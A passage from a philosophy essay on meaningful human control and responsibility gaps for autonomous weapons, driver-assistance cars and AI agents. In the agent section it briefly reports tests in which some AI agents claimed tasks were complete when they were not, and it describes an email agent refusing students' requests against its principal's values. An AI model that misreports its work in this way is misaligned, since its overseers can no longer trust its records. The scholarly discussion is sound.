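Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain "respond" using an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

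The problem Nozick addressed was that a well-supported belief can be true by luck. Suppose a tennis fan watching the Wimbledon final on television leaves to make coffee. She comes back, sees Roger Federer serving for the match, and switches off the television, sure that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and he wins again. The fan's belief is true and she has good evidence for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

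Nozick therefore required two further conditions for knowing some proposition P:

- If P were false, the person would not believe P.
- If P were true, the person would believe P.

A similar pair of conditions applies to a military sensor that reports whether children are near a target. The sensor would report children if any were there, and would not report any if there were none. Both conditions concern what the sensor would do in other circumstances, so a record of correct reports can't establish them by itself.

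Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the danger with a classifier trained to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures without a mistake, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs and not in the husky ones. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

A prediction tool for hospital stays could fail in the same way. Suppose that many past patients with broken hips left on day 17 because their insurance cover ran out. A tool trained on their records might predict day 17 accurately, but its predictions would reflect the old insurance limits rather than the patients' recovery. Testing it on more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

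To meet the condition, a system must track the facts and also behave differently if the relevant people's moral reasons change. A weapon that keeps attacking a bridge after the enemy has surrendered fails, even if it identifies the bridge perfectly, because the reason for destroying the bridge is gone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that systems based on probabilities can meet the condition without being perfect. People have to decide how reliable a system must be, and the threshold will be higher for some purposes than for others.

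### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car. He is still responsible, because he chose to drink when he was sober and knew he would be driving. If somebody secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility traces back to that person instead.

Responsibility for what a complex machine does can usually be traced to several people. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and pilots defer to them by default in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven had argued in earlier work that the pilot must check beforehand, or have someone check for him, whether the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he doesn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent. But no pilot can inspect everything, so he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, the responsibility may be theirs.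 Designers have a duty to give the pilot a system he can check.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into a requirement that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

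The same person has to meet both conditions. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for how it is used. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Everyone is acting in good faith, yet nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count as a responsibility gap. They want tracing to do more than find a culprit afterwards, since a person who meets both conditions can prevent the harm and has a motive to do so.

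### Control without approval, and control for bad ends

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each act. Mark Roorda argued that NATO's procedures for choosing targets could keep an autonomous weapon under control with no operator present during the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before releasing such a weapon, including whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. Requiring generals to know these things doesn't ensure that they can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also thought that the robots of 2018 could not track what the law of war requires on a real battlefield. Their theory therefore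 allows autonomous weapons in principle, but it did not support using the ones that existed then.

Their theory also separates control from good conduct. A commander might know that her weapon can't comply with the law of war and use it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon's behavior fits her reasons, and she understands both the weapon and her own position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the attack is under meaningful human control, and she is plainly culpable for it. Likewise, if an insurer's executives wanted a tool to end cover early and it reliably did so, the tool would be under their control. That would help the patients' lawyers hold the executives responsible, but it wouldn't stop the patients from losing cover.

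Anyone who agrees with Heyns will find this unsatisfying for a different reason. He wanted a person to appreciate the particular life at stake. Someone who set a weapon's limits a month earlier has never considered the particular victim, even if the weapon tracks human reasons well and investigators can easily trace the result.

### A car that needs a supervisor

Driver-assistance systems illustrate both conditions. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

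To track the facts, the car must brake if there is an obstacle ahead and not brake if the road is empty, in whatever light and weather people use it. A car failed to do this in 2016, when its software mistook a large white truck for a piece of sky and the driver died. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that to track reasons, an automated car must always obey the official traffic rules and sometimes follow the unwritten conventions between road users. It need not follow one driver's private interpretation of the rules, so a car that refuses to speed for an impatient owner can still meet this condition. Planners can also improve tracking without changing the software, for example by using a separate lane to keep a car away from cyclists if it can't deal with them safely.

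The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. An engineer may know that low sun can blind a camera but expect the driver to notice, while the driver, who accepted responsibility on a screen full of conditions, may believe that the camera works in any light. The same gap exists between programmers and commanders. Better training and licensing could give drivers the missing knowledge, or manufacturers could be held responsible for what ordinary drivers predictably do. A Miami jury moved in that direction in 2025 when it found Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash.

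Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, applied the two conditions to interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, then a limited test version that also drove on city streets. They analysed 99 of the interviews, which lasted 78 minutes on average. For tracking, they searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety features and assessed from each remark whether the feature worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it.

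More than 80% of the remarks about blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping were positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings were inconsistent. Drivers credited them with preventing crashes, but also said that the car sometimes failed to react to debris or braked when nothing was in its way ("phantom braking"). Sometimes a feature worked as designed and still alarmed the driver, for example when the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles.

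To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues treated the driver as the accountable person because Tesla's terms assign that role to the driver. They asked whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently, and the results also varied with drivers' confidence and with which of the two systems they used.

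The study quotes some drivers' remarks as examples of successful tracking. One driver trusted the car so much that "I don't pay as close attention to where I am in the lane". Another, who has no peripheral vision on the right side, said that driving through Atlanta would be impossible without Autopilot. Both were praising the car, but both were also supposed to take over if it failed, and the second doubted being able to drive there without it. The two conditions can therefore conflict, because a car that tracks well gives its supervisor less reason to pay attention.

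The study can't show how common these problems are. Suryana and colleagues recruited drivers through Tesla interest groups, and Tesla had given the test version only to owners with good safety scores. The percentages are shares of the drivers' remarks, not of their journeys. Drivers could report only the failures they noticed, and the researchers didn't interview the pedestrians.

### Whose reasons count?

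Suryana and colleagues use the word "expectations" instead of "reasons", and judge drivers' expectations by whether the drivers felt safe. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier analysis of interviews with Full Self-Driving users, found that feelings of safety and trust were associated with better tracking of drivers' reasons, with notable exceptions. But a passenger can feel safe in a dangerous car, so tracking what people expect may not be the same as tracking their reasons.

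The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, the considerations that really count in favour of acting. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that he distinguishes these from motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts. A driver who is late for work may want the car to pass a school at 50 miles an hour, and that desire is a motivating reason. The children crossing the road are a normative reason to slow down, whether or not the driver has thought about them.

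Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports him. The agoraphobic man has a motive for staying indoors, his fear, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reason for going out.

However, the normative interpretation conflicts with the example of the commander who deliberately makes an unlawful attack. There was no good reason for the attack, so her weapon can't have tracked one. On this interpretation, the weapon was therefore not under meaningful human control, even though she is obviously responsible for the attack.

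The other problem is that a reason may not belong to any one person. The children's safety is a reason for the driver to want the car to slow down, but it is equally a reason for the engineer and the mayor. If moral reasons apply to everybody, as utilitarians think, then the car can track them without it being clear who controls the car. Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. A supervisor has a particular reason to see that her own students get help, so a system that tracks this reason is tracking hers. Baum and colleagues accept that their reply works only where somebody has such a role.

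A simpler solution is to stop using tracking to decide who is responsible. Tracking would then test whether the system responds to good reasons, and tracing would identify who must answer for it. This also resolves the commander's case, because the attack traces directly to her even though her weapon fails the tracking test. The solution implies that a person can be fully to blame for a system that was not under meaningful human control. That seems acceptable, since people are often to blame because they let something get out of control.

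Tracking is also hard to measure. Engineers can test whether a system tracks facts by changing one fact at a time, such as putting the husky in the snow. An auditor could give an insurer's tool two patients who are identical except that one has to climb stairs to reach her bedroom, and see whether the discharge date changes. Reasons are harder to vary, because somebody must first decide which ones matter and how much. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana's doctoral dissertation, describes translating human reasons into a form a computer can process, so that an extra layer of software can evaluate the car's possible paths against them. This makes the choice of reasons explicit, but people can still disagree with it. Suryana also put forward for debate the proposition that nobody will ever hear that a system is "fully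 under meaningful human control".

### Can distant designers be responsible?

The drunk driver knew the danger when he ordered his drink, but an engineer who trained a vision system three years before a crash may never have been aware of the danger in the same way. She may have foreseen that the system would make errors, but not the one that caused the crash. Matthias argued in his discussion of the Mars rover that such general knowledge doesn't make someone responsible for a particular error.

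Tracing requires someone who understood what the system could do and what its effects might be, but that person need not have foreseen the particular crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't claim that every system has such a person. If nobody meets the conditions, the system is not under meaningful human control, and its makers have more work to do. The objection is therefore strongest against systems that nobody understands well enough, and those systems also fail the theory's conditions.

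It is less clear what the makers should do about it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that engineers could aim for, and illustrates them with an automated car and an imaginary hiring system. In the hiring system, applicants record answers on video, and software scores traits such as creativity from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

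First, the makers should state the situations in which the system may operate. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather that a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add moral limits, since a hammer can be used as a weapon but should not be. In hiring, the employer may want to reduce discrimination, while applicants want control over how they present themselves. The makers have to examine such conflicts openly, and may conclude that software should not do the task. Software can keep a car inside a permitted area, but moral boundaries remain unclear, so people have to judge when the system has crossed one.

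Second, people and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A car is dangerous if the driver believes the software is in control while the software is set to rely on the driver. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may mean different things by "teamwork", and the software may represent it in a third way.

The third property adapts a principle from earlier research on human-machine systems:

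ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. A car that warns its driver at the last second leaves her with authority but not the ability to use it. The insurance doctor with two hundred forms likewise may reject any recommendation but has no time to find out which ones to reject. If his employer punishes rejections, as the Minnesota plaintiffs allege, even his authority is doubtful. This principle adds a requirement missing from Horowitz and Scharre's three components, that the person be free to disagree with the machine.

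Finally, human decisions should be explicitly linked to the system's actions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the design or use of a system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it, so companies have to keep records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did. These links would make it much harder for a designer to avoid responsibility by pointing to the number of people involved. But a record showing who chose the training data doesn't prove that this person could have foreseen the harm. The four properties have also so far been illustrated with examples rather than tested.

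### Extending the will and handing it over

Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, and he rejects the tracking condition as too demanding. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and a colleague who would fall ill at that temperature is coming to visit. He then has a moral reason to raise the temperature. The thermostat doesn't respond to that reason, but Wood argues that it is still under his control. If the colleague falls ill, it is because Wood forgot to change the setting.

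Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that tracking applies to the thermostat and its owner together, and that an attentive owner would have turned up the heat. But this answer is of little use once a weapon is operating away from its owner. Wood proposes setting limits in advance so that the machine doesn't meet situations it can't handle.

Some limits come from the hardware. A weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also limit where and when a weapon operates. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They could also require its radar, sound and vibration sensors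 to agree before it fires, and give it a list of markings that identify what it must not attack. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control requires people only in the policy loop.

Wood calls a machine used in this way a will-extending system. Its user has decided what should happen and understands the machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. With a will-offloading system, people hand the decision over to the machine. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. She sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, and she may trust the software more than herself. If she simply defers to it, she has no meaningful control, even though she approves every strike. On this view, a person in the loop can have less control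 than someone who launches a weapon and then leaves it unsupervised.

The distinction explains what is wrong with the doctor who signs without reading, but it is less clear when several people's wills are involved. If executives set a target for ending care and a tool helps them meet it, the tool extends their will while the doctors hand over theirs. Wood considers a similar objection, about senior officers who set the parameters of a targeting tool and leave analysts to follow its recommendations. He replies that the user of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement in advance, whereas with the targeting tool people become involved only after it has made a recommendation. But this contrast depends on how people behave, since an officer can launch a weapon without thinking and an analyst can question every recommendation. Wood acknowledges that design and training affect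 whether people defer.

Wood also sets a low bar for control. If the anti-tank weapon destroys a bulldozer at night, he still counts it as controlled, because the soldier knew this might happen and took precautions. That makes the soldier responsible, but it doesn't show that the precautions were good enough for the bulldozer's driver. The argument also relies on competent users acting in good faith and on software that doesn't learn during use, so it doesn't address the learning machines that led Matthias to describe responsibility gaps.

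### Agents that act for months

Setting limits is easiest for a short mission in a known place. AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, may work continuously on tasks that nobody can list beforehand. Baum and colleagues argue that overseeing these agents requires much more preparation.

They imagine the head of a research group who lets an agent handle her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, processing dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each action, she would lose the benefit of delegating. Each refusal seems reasonable, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away far more students than journalists. She would never have agreed to this, but she could not have detected it from any single refusal.

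Baum and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing proximal from distal reasons, a distinction Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci introduced in a discussion of cars. Proximal reasons are close to an action, such as the reason to brake now. Distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as getting home safely. The agent tracked its proximal reasons perfectly but failed to track the group leader's commitment to her students.

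She therefore has to write down her distal reasons before the agent starts, in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which values should guide it in cases the rules don't cover, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She might forbid it to send out unpublished manuscripts, say that students' requests matter more than a tidy calendar, and tell it to consult her if it has declined several students in one week. She then reads the agent's records, looks for patterns she dislikes, and revises the agenda. The technology must let her express reasons and exceptions as well as rules, keep records that a person can read, and apply her revisions promptly.

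Baum and colleagues say they aim to close a control gap, a shortfall in control that leaves a machine's risks morally unacceptable, rather than to find someone to blame. But their account also covers the responsibility of people who act long before any harm occurs. Suppose the agenda was sensible, the group leader checked the records conscientiously, and the agent still exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. They think she owes the draft's author an explanation even though she isn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions against this type of harm. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. If the software couldn't follow a reasonable agenda, its provider owes an explanation too, and neither party's duty reduces the other's. This view of distant designers is more plausible than blaming them for every unforeseen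 error, though it gives the victim only an explanation and leaves compensation to the law.

The weak point is the time it takes. Someone who delegates her correspondence because she is busy must now write an agenda, study the agent's records and keep revising both her instructions and her habits. Baum and colleagues concede that people without support will fail at this, and that agendas and inspections can become empty exercises to satisfy regulators. The records may also mislead her, and the paper cites tests of working agents in which some reported that a task was complete when it wasn't. Baum and colleagues conclude that if nobody can meet the requirements for a high-risk agent, nobody should deploy it yet.

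They also limit their account to one person supervising her own agents. If the students use agents too, the refusals may result from negotiations between agents following different people's agendas, and none of those people will have written an agenda for the overall outcome.

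## The case that responsibility can be assigned without a human in each decision

When a chemical plant poisons a river, investigators can blame whoever neglected the valves without finding anyone who decided to poison it. A court may also make the company pay, even if its staff did nothing wrong. Some philosophers think that people and firms can be held responsible for autonomous machines in the same way. On this view, a machine may make grave decisions alone, because responsibility doesn't depend on a person approving each one.

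The position combines three claims. The first is that responsibility gaps don't exist, because every harm is either an accident for which nobody deserves blame or the fault of someone who acted earlier. The second is that gaps may exist but do little damage, and are sometimes welcome. The third is that if machines make fewer mistakes than people, insisting on a human decision leads to more deaths. One of these claims can hold where another fails. There might be nobody to hold responsible when a car that rarely crashes does crash, and an engineer could be clearly at fault for the crash of a car that drove worse than any human.

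### Blameless or traceable

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They think people who see a gap have overlooked one of two possibilities.

The harm may be nobody's fault. *Artificial agents* (2024), a later paper by the same two philosophers, gives the example of a sober and careful driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. However terrible the result, nobody concludes that there is blame left to assign.

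Blame may also belong to someone who was not present. A person who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash, even though someone else was driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the people who design, build and regulate a machine its "enablers". A self-driving car has no driver to blame, but its enablers may have been negligent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a similar answer to the worry that people will use machines to escape blame, arguing that anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

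Matthias would agree that nobody deserves blame when his Mars rover drives into a hole, but he calls this a gap, while Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it an accident. "Accident" seems right for the rover but odd for an attack by Sparrow's aircraft on soldiers who have surrendered. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reply that Sparrow was wrong to compare the aircraft with a human pilot. If the machine has no moral understanding, it is more like a young child, and nobody thinks that someone must always be to blame for what a young child does. That is true, but people who hear that a toddler has shot a neighbour do ask who left the gun within reach. The comparison therefore leads back to the question of whether the enablers are to blame.

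They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, yet no human can be blamed. They hold that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. On these premises, it must be possible to assign the blame, which contradicts the part of the definition that says no human can be blamed.

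This argument is hasty, because a bankrupt arguably still has a reason to repay his creditors even though he can't. It also works only against definitions of a gap on which blame really is fitting. There is no contradiction if a gap is a harm for which blame only seems fitting. The better part of their case is the advice to look for an excuse, or for a culprit earlier in the chain of events, before declaring a gap.

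### Commanders and risk-takers

Sparrow thought it unfair to blame an officer for a target that the weapon selected. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that officers already share the blame for what their soldiers choose to do, and that the law holds them responsible for what they should have known. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape of a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman considers Green fully to blame, but he also blames the superiors who left him on duty and would call them negligent even if Green had never killed anyone.

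A weapon that fights well but can't recognise what matters morally is like Green in that its commander has to know its limits and keep it out of situations it can't handle. The US Navy had to do this with Captor, an undersea mine from the 1970s that launched a torpedo at anything that sounded like a Soviet submarine. The mine couldn't tell whether the US and the Soviet Union were at war, so people had to decide when and where to lay it. For more capable weapons, Schieman recommends the caution that the law shows towards teenagers, who are allowed to do less than they seem able to. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system, for example, can fire without human approval, but policy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence at close range. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness" to the objection that all this is unfair to commanders.

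Green's commanders, however, had plenty of warning. A weapon that has passed every reasonable test may fail without warning, and an officer who deploys it with care isn't negligent. Her position may still require her to answer for the result, but that makes her accountable, not culpable. Outside the armed forces, there may be no such position. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, observes that nobody has a comparable role when a self-driving car makes an error that its developers couldn't reasonably have predicted.

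*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI law and ethics, argues that the person who uses the machine is responsible because they took a risk. A man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure and couldn't have known that one was coming, but most people would hold him responsible because he knew it might happen and drove anyway. Similarly, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, though not when or where. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility is still possible if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

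Matthias denied that this sort of general knowledge of a risk is enough for responsibility. The driver with epilepsy is a strong counterexample, but it doesn't fully answer him. Every driver knows that cars kill people, yet the careful woman with the sun in her eyes is not to blame. The man with epilepsy is to blame because he knew of his risk and it was too high.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

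Hindriks and Veluwenkamp propose replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. A control gap exists when the control exercised over or by a machine falls short of what is needed to keep its risks morally acceptable.

*Artificial agents* defines a control gap as a shortfall between a machine's causal control and the moral control it ought to have or emulate. Causal control is the machine's actual power to bring about effects. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which Fischer and Ravizza called guidance control. A machine without moral understanding can't have moral control, but it can emulate it by behaving as if it responded to reasons, for instance by slowing down outside a school.

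A driverless car that can't recognise wheelchairs has a control gap from the day it leaves the factory, even if it never encounters a wheelchair. The main advantage of the concept is that people can act on such a gap by keeping the car off the road before it harms anyone. Those who focus on responsibility gaps have to wait for a harm and then search for a culprit, and finding one doesn't by itself make the next car safer.

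The enablers have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control, a duty to make sure that the machine has no such gap. If they neglect it, they are to blame for the neglect, and indirectly for any crash that results. The two philosophers describe four ways to fulfil the duty:

- turn the machine into a genuine moral agent;
- give its operators meaningful human control, so that they can step in;
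- add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage;
- change the conditions in which it works, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Human intervention is only one of the four ways to reduce risk. If a fence around a robot reduces the risk enough, nobody needs to supervise each movement.

The weakness is that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks don't say how to set the limit on what is "acceptable", though that limit determines whether a death counts as an accident or as somebody's fault. They say that it may differ between kinds of agent and may be stricter for machines, since people forgive some failings in one another that they wouldn't forgive in a product. If an insurer's software sends patients home early and one in fifty has a serious fall, the insurer may consider that rate acceptable even if the patients don't. A lenient regulator could set the limit so that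 a good deal of negligence is treated as bad luck.

Veluwenkamp (2025) has since revised the scheme in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*. He argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into control misalignments, which are faults in how control is distributed, and epistemic responsibility gaps, which are difficulties in finding out who is to blame. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which the handbook chapter discusses as a problem of many hands, is an example of the second. It capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had provided no light to warn the captain. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to say for what.

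This revision restores part of the old worry, because if nobody can identify the culprit, the victim is little better off than if there were none. But good records and competent investigators would help more with this problem than a person who approves each decision.

### Would a gap do any harm?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that even if such gaps exist, they wouldn't give people a reason to stop taking care, which is the usual objection to them. Königs imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and releases it without trying to work out what could go wrong. It injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she couldn't have predicted its behaviour. So a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness, let alone malice. Careless or malicious people still have to fear blame, damages and punishment. If any gaps remain, they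 protect only people who took proper care, and there is no reason to deter them.

But Königs has his engineer design, build and operate the vehicle alone, which removes the problem of many hands. Real systems seldom have a single maker. If forty people at six companies were each slightly careless, each may deserve only slight blame, which may not deter any of them. Königs expects some of his findings to carry over to such cases. The finding about deterrence carries over only if one organization can bear the whole cost, such as a company that has to pay in full and so has a reason to supervise its staff and suppliers.

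In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne (2025) compares a harmless responsibility gap to a calamity that bothers nobody. That point is mostly about words, but he also raises a practical difficulty. People usually infer that a manufacturer was careless from the harm its product did. If investigators can't connect the machine's behaviour to anything the manufacturer did, they can't tell a careless firm from a careful one. Champagne is thinking of machines so independent that even a perfectly conscientious company could not influence what they do. No current product is that independent, since its makers choose the training data, the tests and the limits on its use. The difficulty still exists in a milder form, because deterrence depends on what investigators can prove as well as on what people deserve.

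Königs also answers Sparrow's charge that killing people when nobody is responsible treats them like vermin. He suggests that an army can show respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute of silence. The best way is not to kill civilians, and an accurate autonomous weapon may help with that. The handbook chapter similarly suggests that a funeral affirms the value of the dead without anyone being punished. But a funeral also does this for someone who died in a flood, so it can't express that a death was a wrong. The relatives of a man bombed after surrendering want someone to admit that his death was a wrong.

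### Handing over tragic choices

John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses choices in which something of value is lost whatever one does, such as when a doctor must decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher contrasts conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. A man who thought he had married on a Friday gives up that belief when he learns it was a Saturday. But if he chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York, he still wishes he could have done both. Danaher thinks moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires. The doctor may have good reason to save one patient, but she still has an obligation to the other.

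People cope with such choices by pretending they were easy, by passing them to somebody else, or by taking responsibility and living with the regret. Passing them on often just moves the distress to others, such as the workers who screen violent and abusive posts for Facebook. People who take responsibility may be punished for resolving a dilemma that had no right answer. A machine feels no distress, so handing it the choice relieves one person without burdening another. This works only if nobody then blames the person who handed it over, so Danaher sees the responsibility gap as part of the benefit.

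*The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that culpability is bad for the person who bears it, and that young adults now bear much of it for their countries in war. It concludes that states are obliged to use autonomous weapons once these comply with the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody can get rid of responsibility by handing a decision to a machine. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and the result is bad, he thinks they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field between them. He says it was sensible to ask her, and they aren't responsible for her ruling. But the arbitrator can explain her ruling and answer for it, so the example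 shows only that responsibility can move from one person to another, when Danaher needs to show that it can disappear.

It also matters who decides that a choice is tragic. An insurer could say that every day of cover for one patient is money it can't spend on another. That may be true for a public hospital with a fixed budget, but it is a convenient excuse for a company that promised the cover and may profit from ending it early. Danaher recognizes this danger. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and social insurance funds to compensate people who suffer serious unexpected harm. Yet he also thinks that a machine whose trade-offs stay obscure may sometimes be preferable to one that makes them explicit, although a patient who didn't get the ventilator may accept that nobody is to blame and still want to know why.

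### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do at the same task, leaving the task to people causes avoidable deaths. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of blame. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, makes it when it reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had earlier made the same argument about soldiers, saying that a robot can wait until it is sure of its target because it has no life to protect, and that it doesn't shoot out of fear or revenge.

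The argument is stronger for cars than for weapons. Arkin was predicting what future machines would do, while driverless cars have a record on public streets that anyone can compare with that of human drivers on similar roads. A good record shows only that the machine alone does better than a person alone, not whether adding a human supervisor would improve or worsen the machine's performance.

A total can also hide who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people in a city each year and driverless cars only 20. Some of those 20 may be people whom no human would have hit. If most of them used wheelchairs, because the software recognises wheelchairs badly, they would have a serious complaint, and pointing to the 80 fewer injuries overall would not answer it.

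Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons. They adopt just war theory's assumption that benefits to some people don't simply outweigh wrongs to others. For them, the crucial issue is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, rather than responsibility or the number of deaths. On such a view, a weapon that spared soldiers by exposing villagers to more danger could be wrong even if fewer people died overall. They think that some weapons will pass this test, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate their design and manufacture.

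Even if the risks are fair, some people still get hurt. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how these victims can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes such as resentment. A cyclist knocked down by a driverless car may have nobody to resent if its makers took every reasonable precaution. But she can still demand an explanation and money for her treatment, and a company is usually better able than a driver to provide both. Its engineers may also be able to correct the fault in every car at once, which punishing a driver could not do.

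### Making the machine a legal person

Some people would rather hold the machine itself responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with companies, which have long been legal persons. He would allow AI systems in high-stakes settings only if they, or at least their legal representatives, can bear responsibility for what they do.

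Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that if human representatives answer for the machine, there was little puzzle about who is responsible in the first place. They add that assigning responsibility does not fix insufficient control. For example, making a car a legal person would not help it recognise wheelchairs.

Another objection to making software a legal person is practical. A company has assets to pay damages, and the people in it may lose their jobs. Software would need money or insurance from somebody else. If its maker supplied enough, the law could simply have made the maker pay, but if the maker supplied too little, the software's legal status would shield the maker from victims' claims.

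Legal liability doesn't require a machine to have feelings, since courts fine companies that have none. Blame is different because, as Sparrow pointed out, present machines can't suffer. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* leaves open the possibility that future machines could. It describes a scientist who replaces a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same work, and asks whether it is still absurd to think that a robot might feel pain. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies to Sparrow by taking seriously the possibility of responsible robots, though his objection to sending a moral person into battle would apply to such robots too.

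### Volunteering for the blame

A person might instead offer to answer for the machine. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, in exchange for the prestige of the office. Maximilian Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether certain people could take responsibility for a harm simply by saying so, through a speech act. According to Champagne, Kiener thinks they can do this even after the event.

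Saying "I take the blame" doesn't make anyone blameworthy, however. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of his crime. If a general tested a weapon thoroughly and had no reason to expect the massacre that followed, accepting blame doesn't change what she knew or could have prevented. Volunteering can still close a gap in accountability, though not in culpability, because she can take on duties such as explaining what happened, apologising to the relatives and seeing that they receive compensation.

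A general who promises in advance to answer for everything a weapon does has a strong reason to reject a bad one. Champagne thinks that companies will put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences before releasing a machine, because afterwards they can claim that nothing they did caused the harm. This works if the person who signs the promise is free to refuse. A junior employee whose job requires her to sign isn't free to refuse, and her signature gives the company someone to blame without giving her any control over the machine.

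## The case that human oversight can shift blame onto the wrong person

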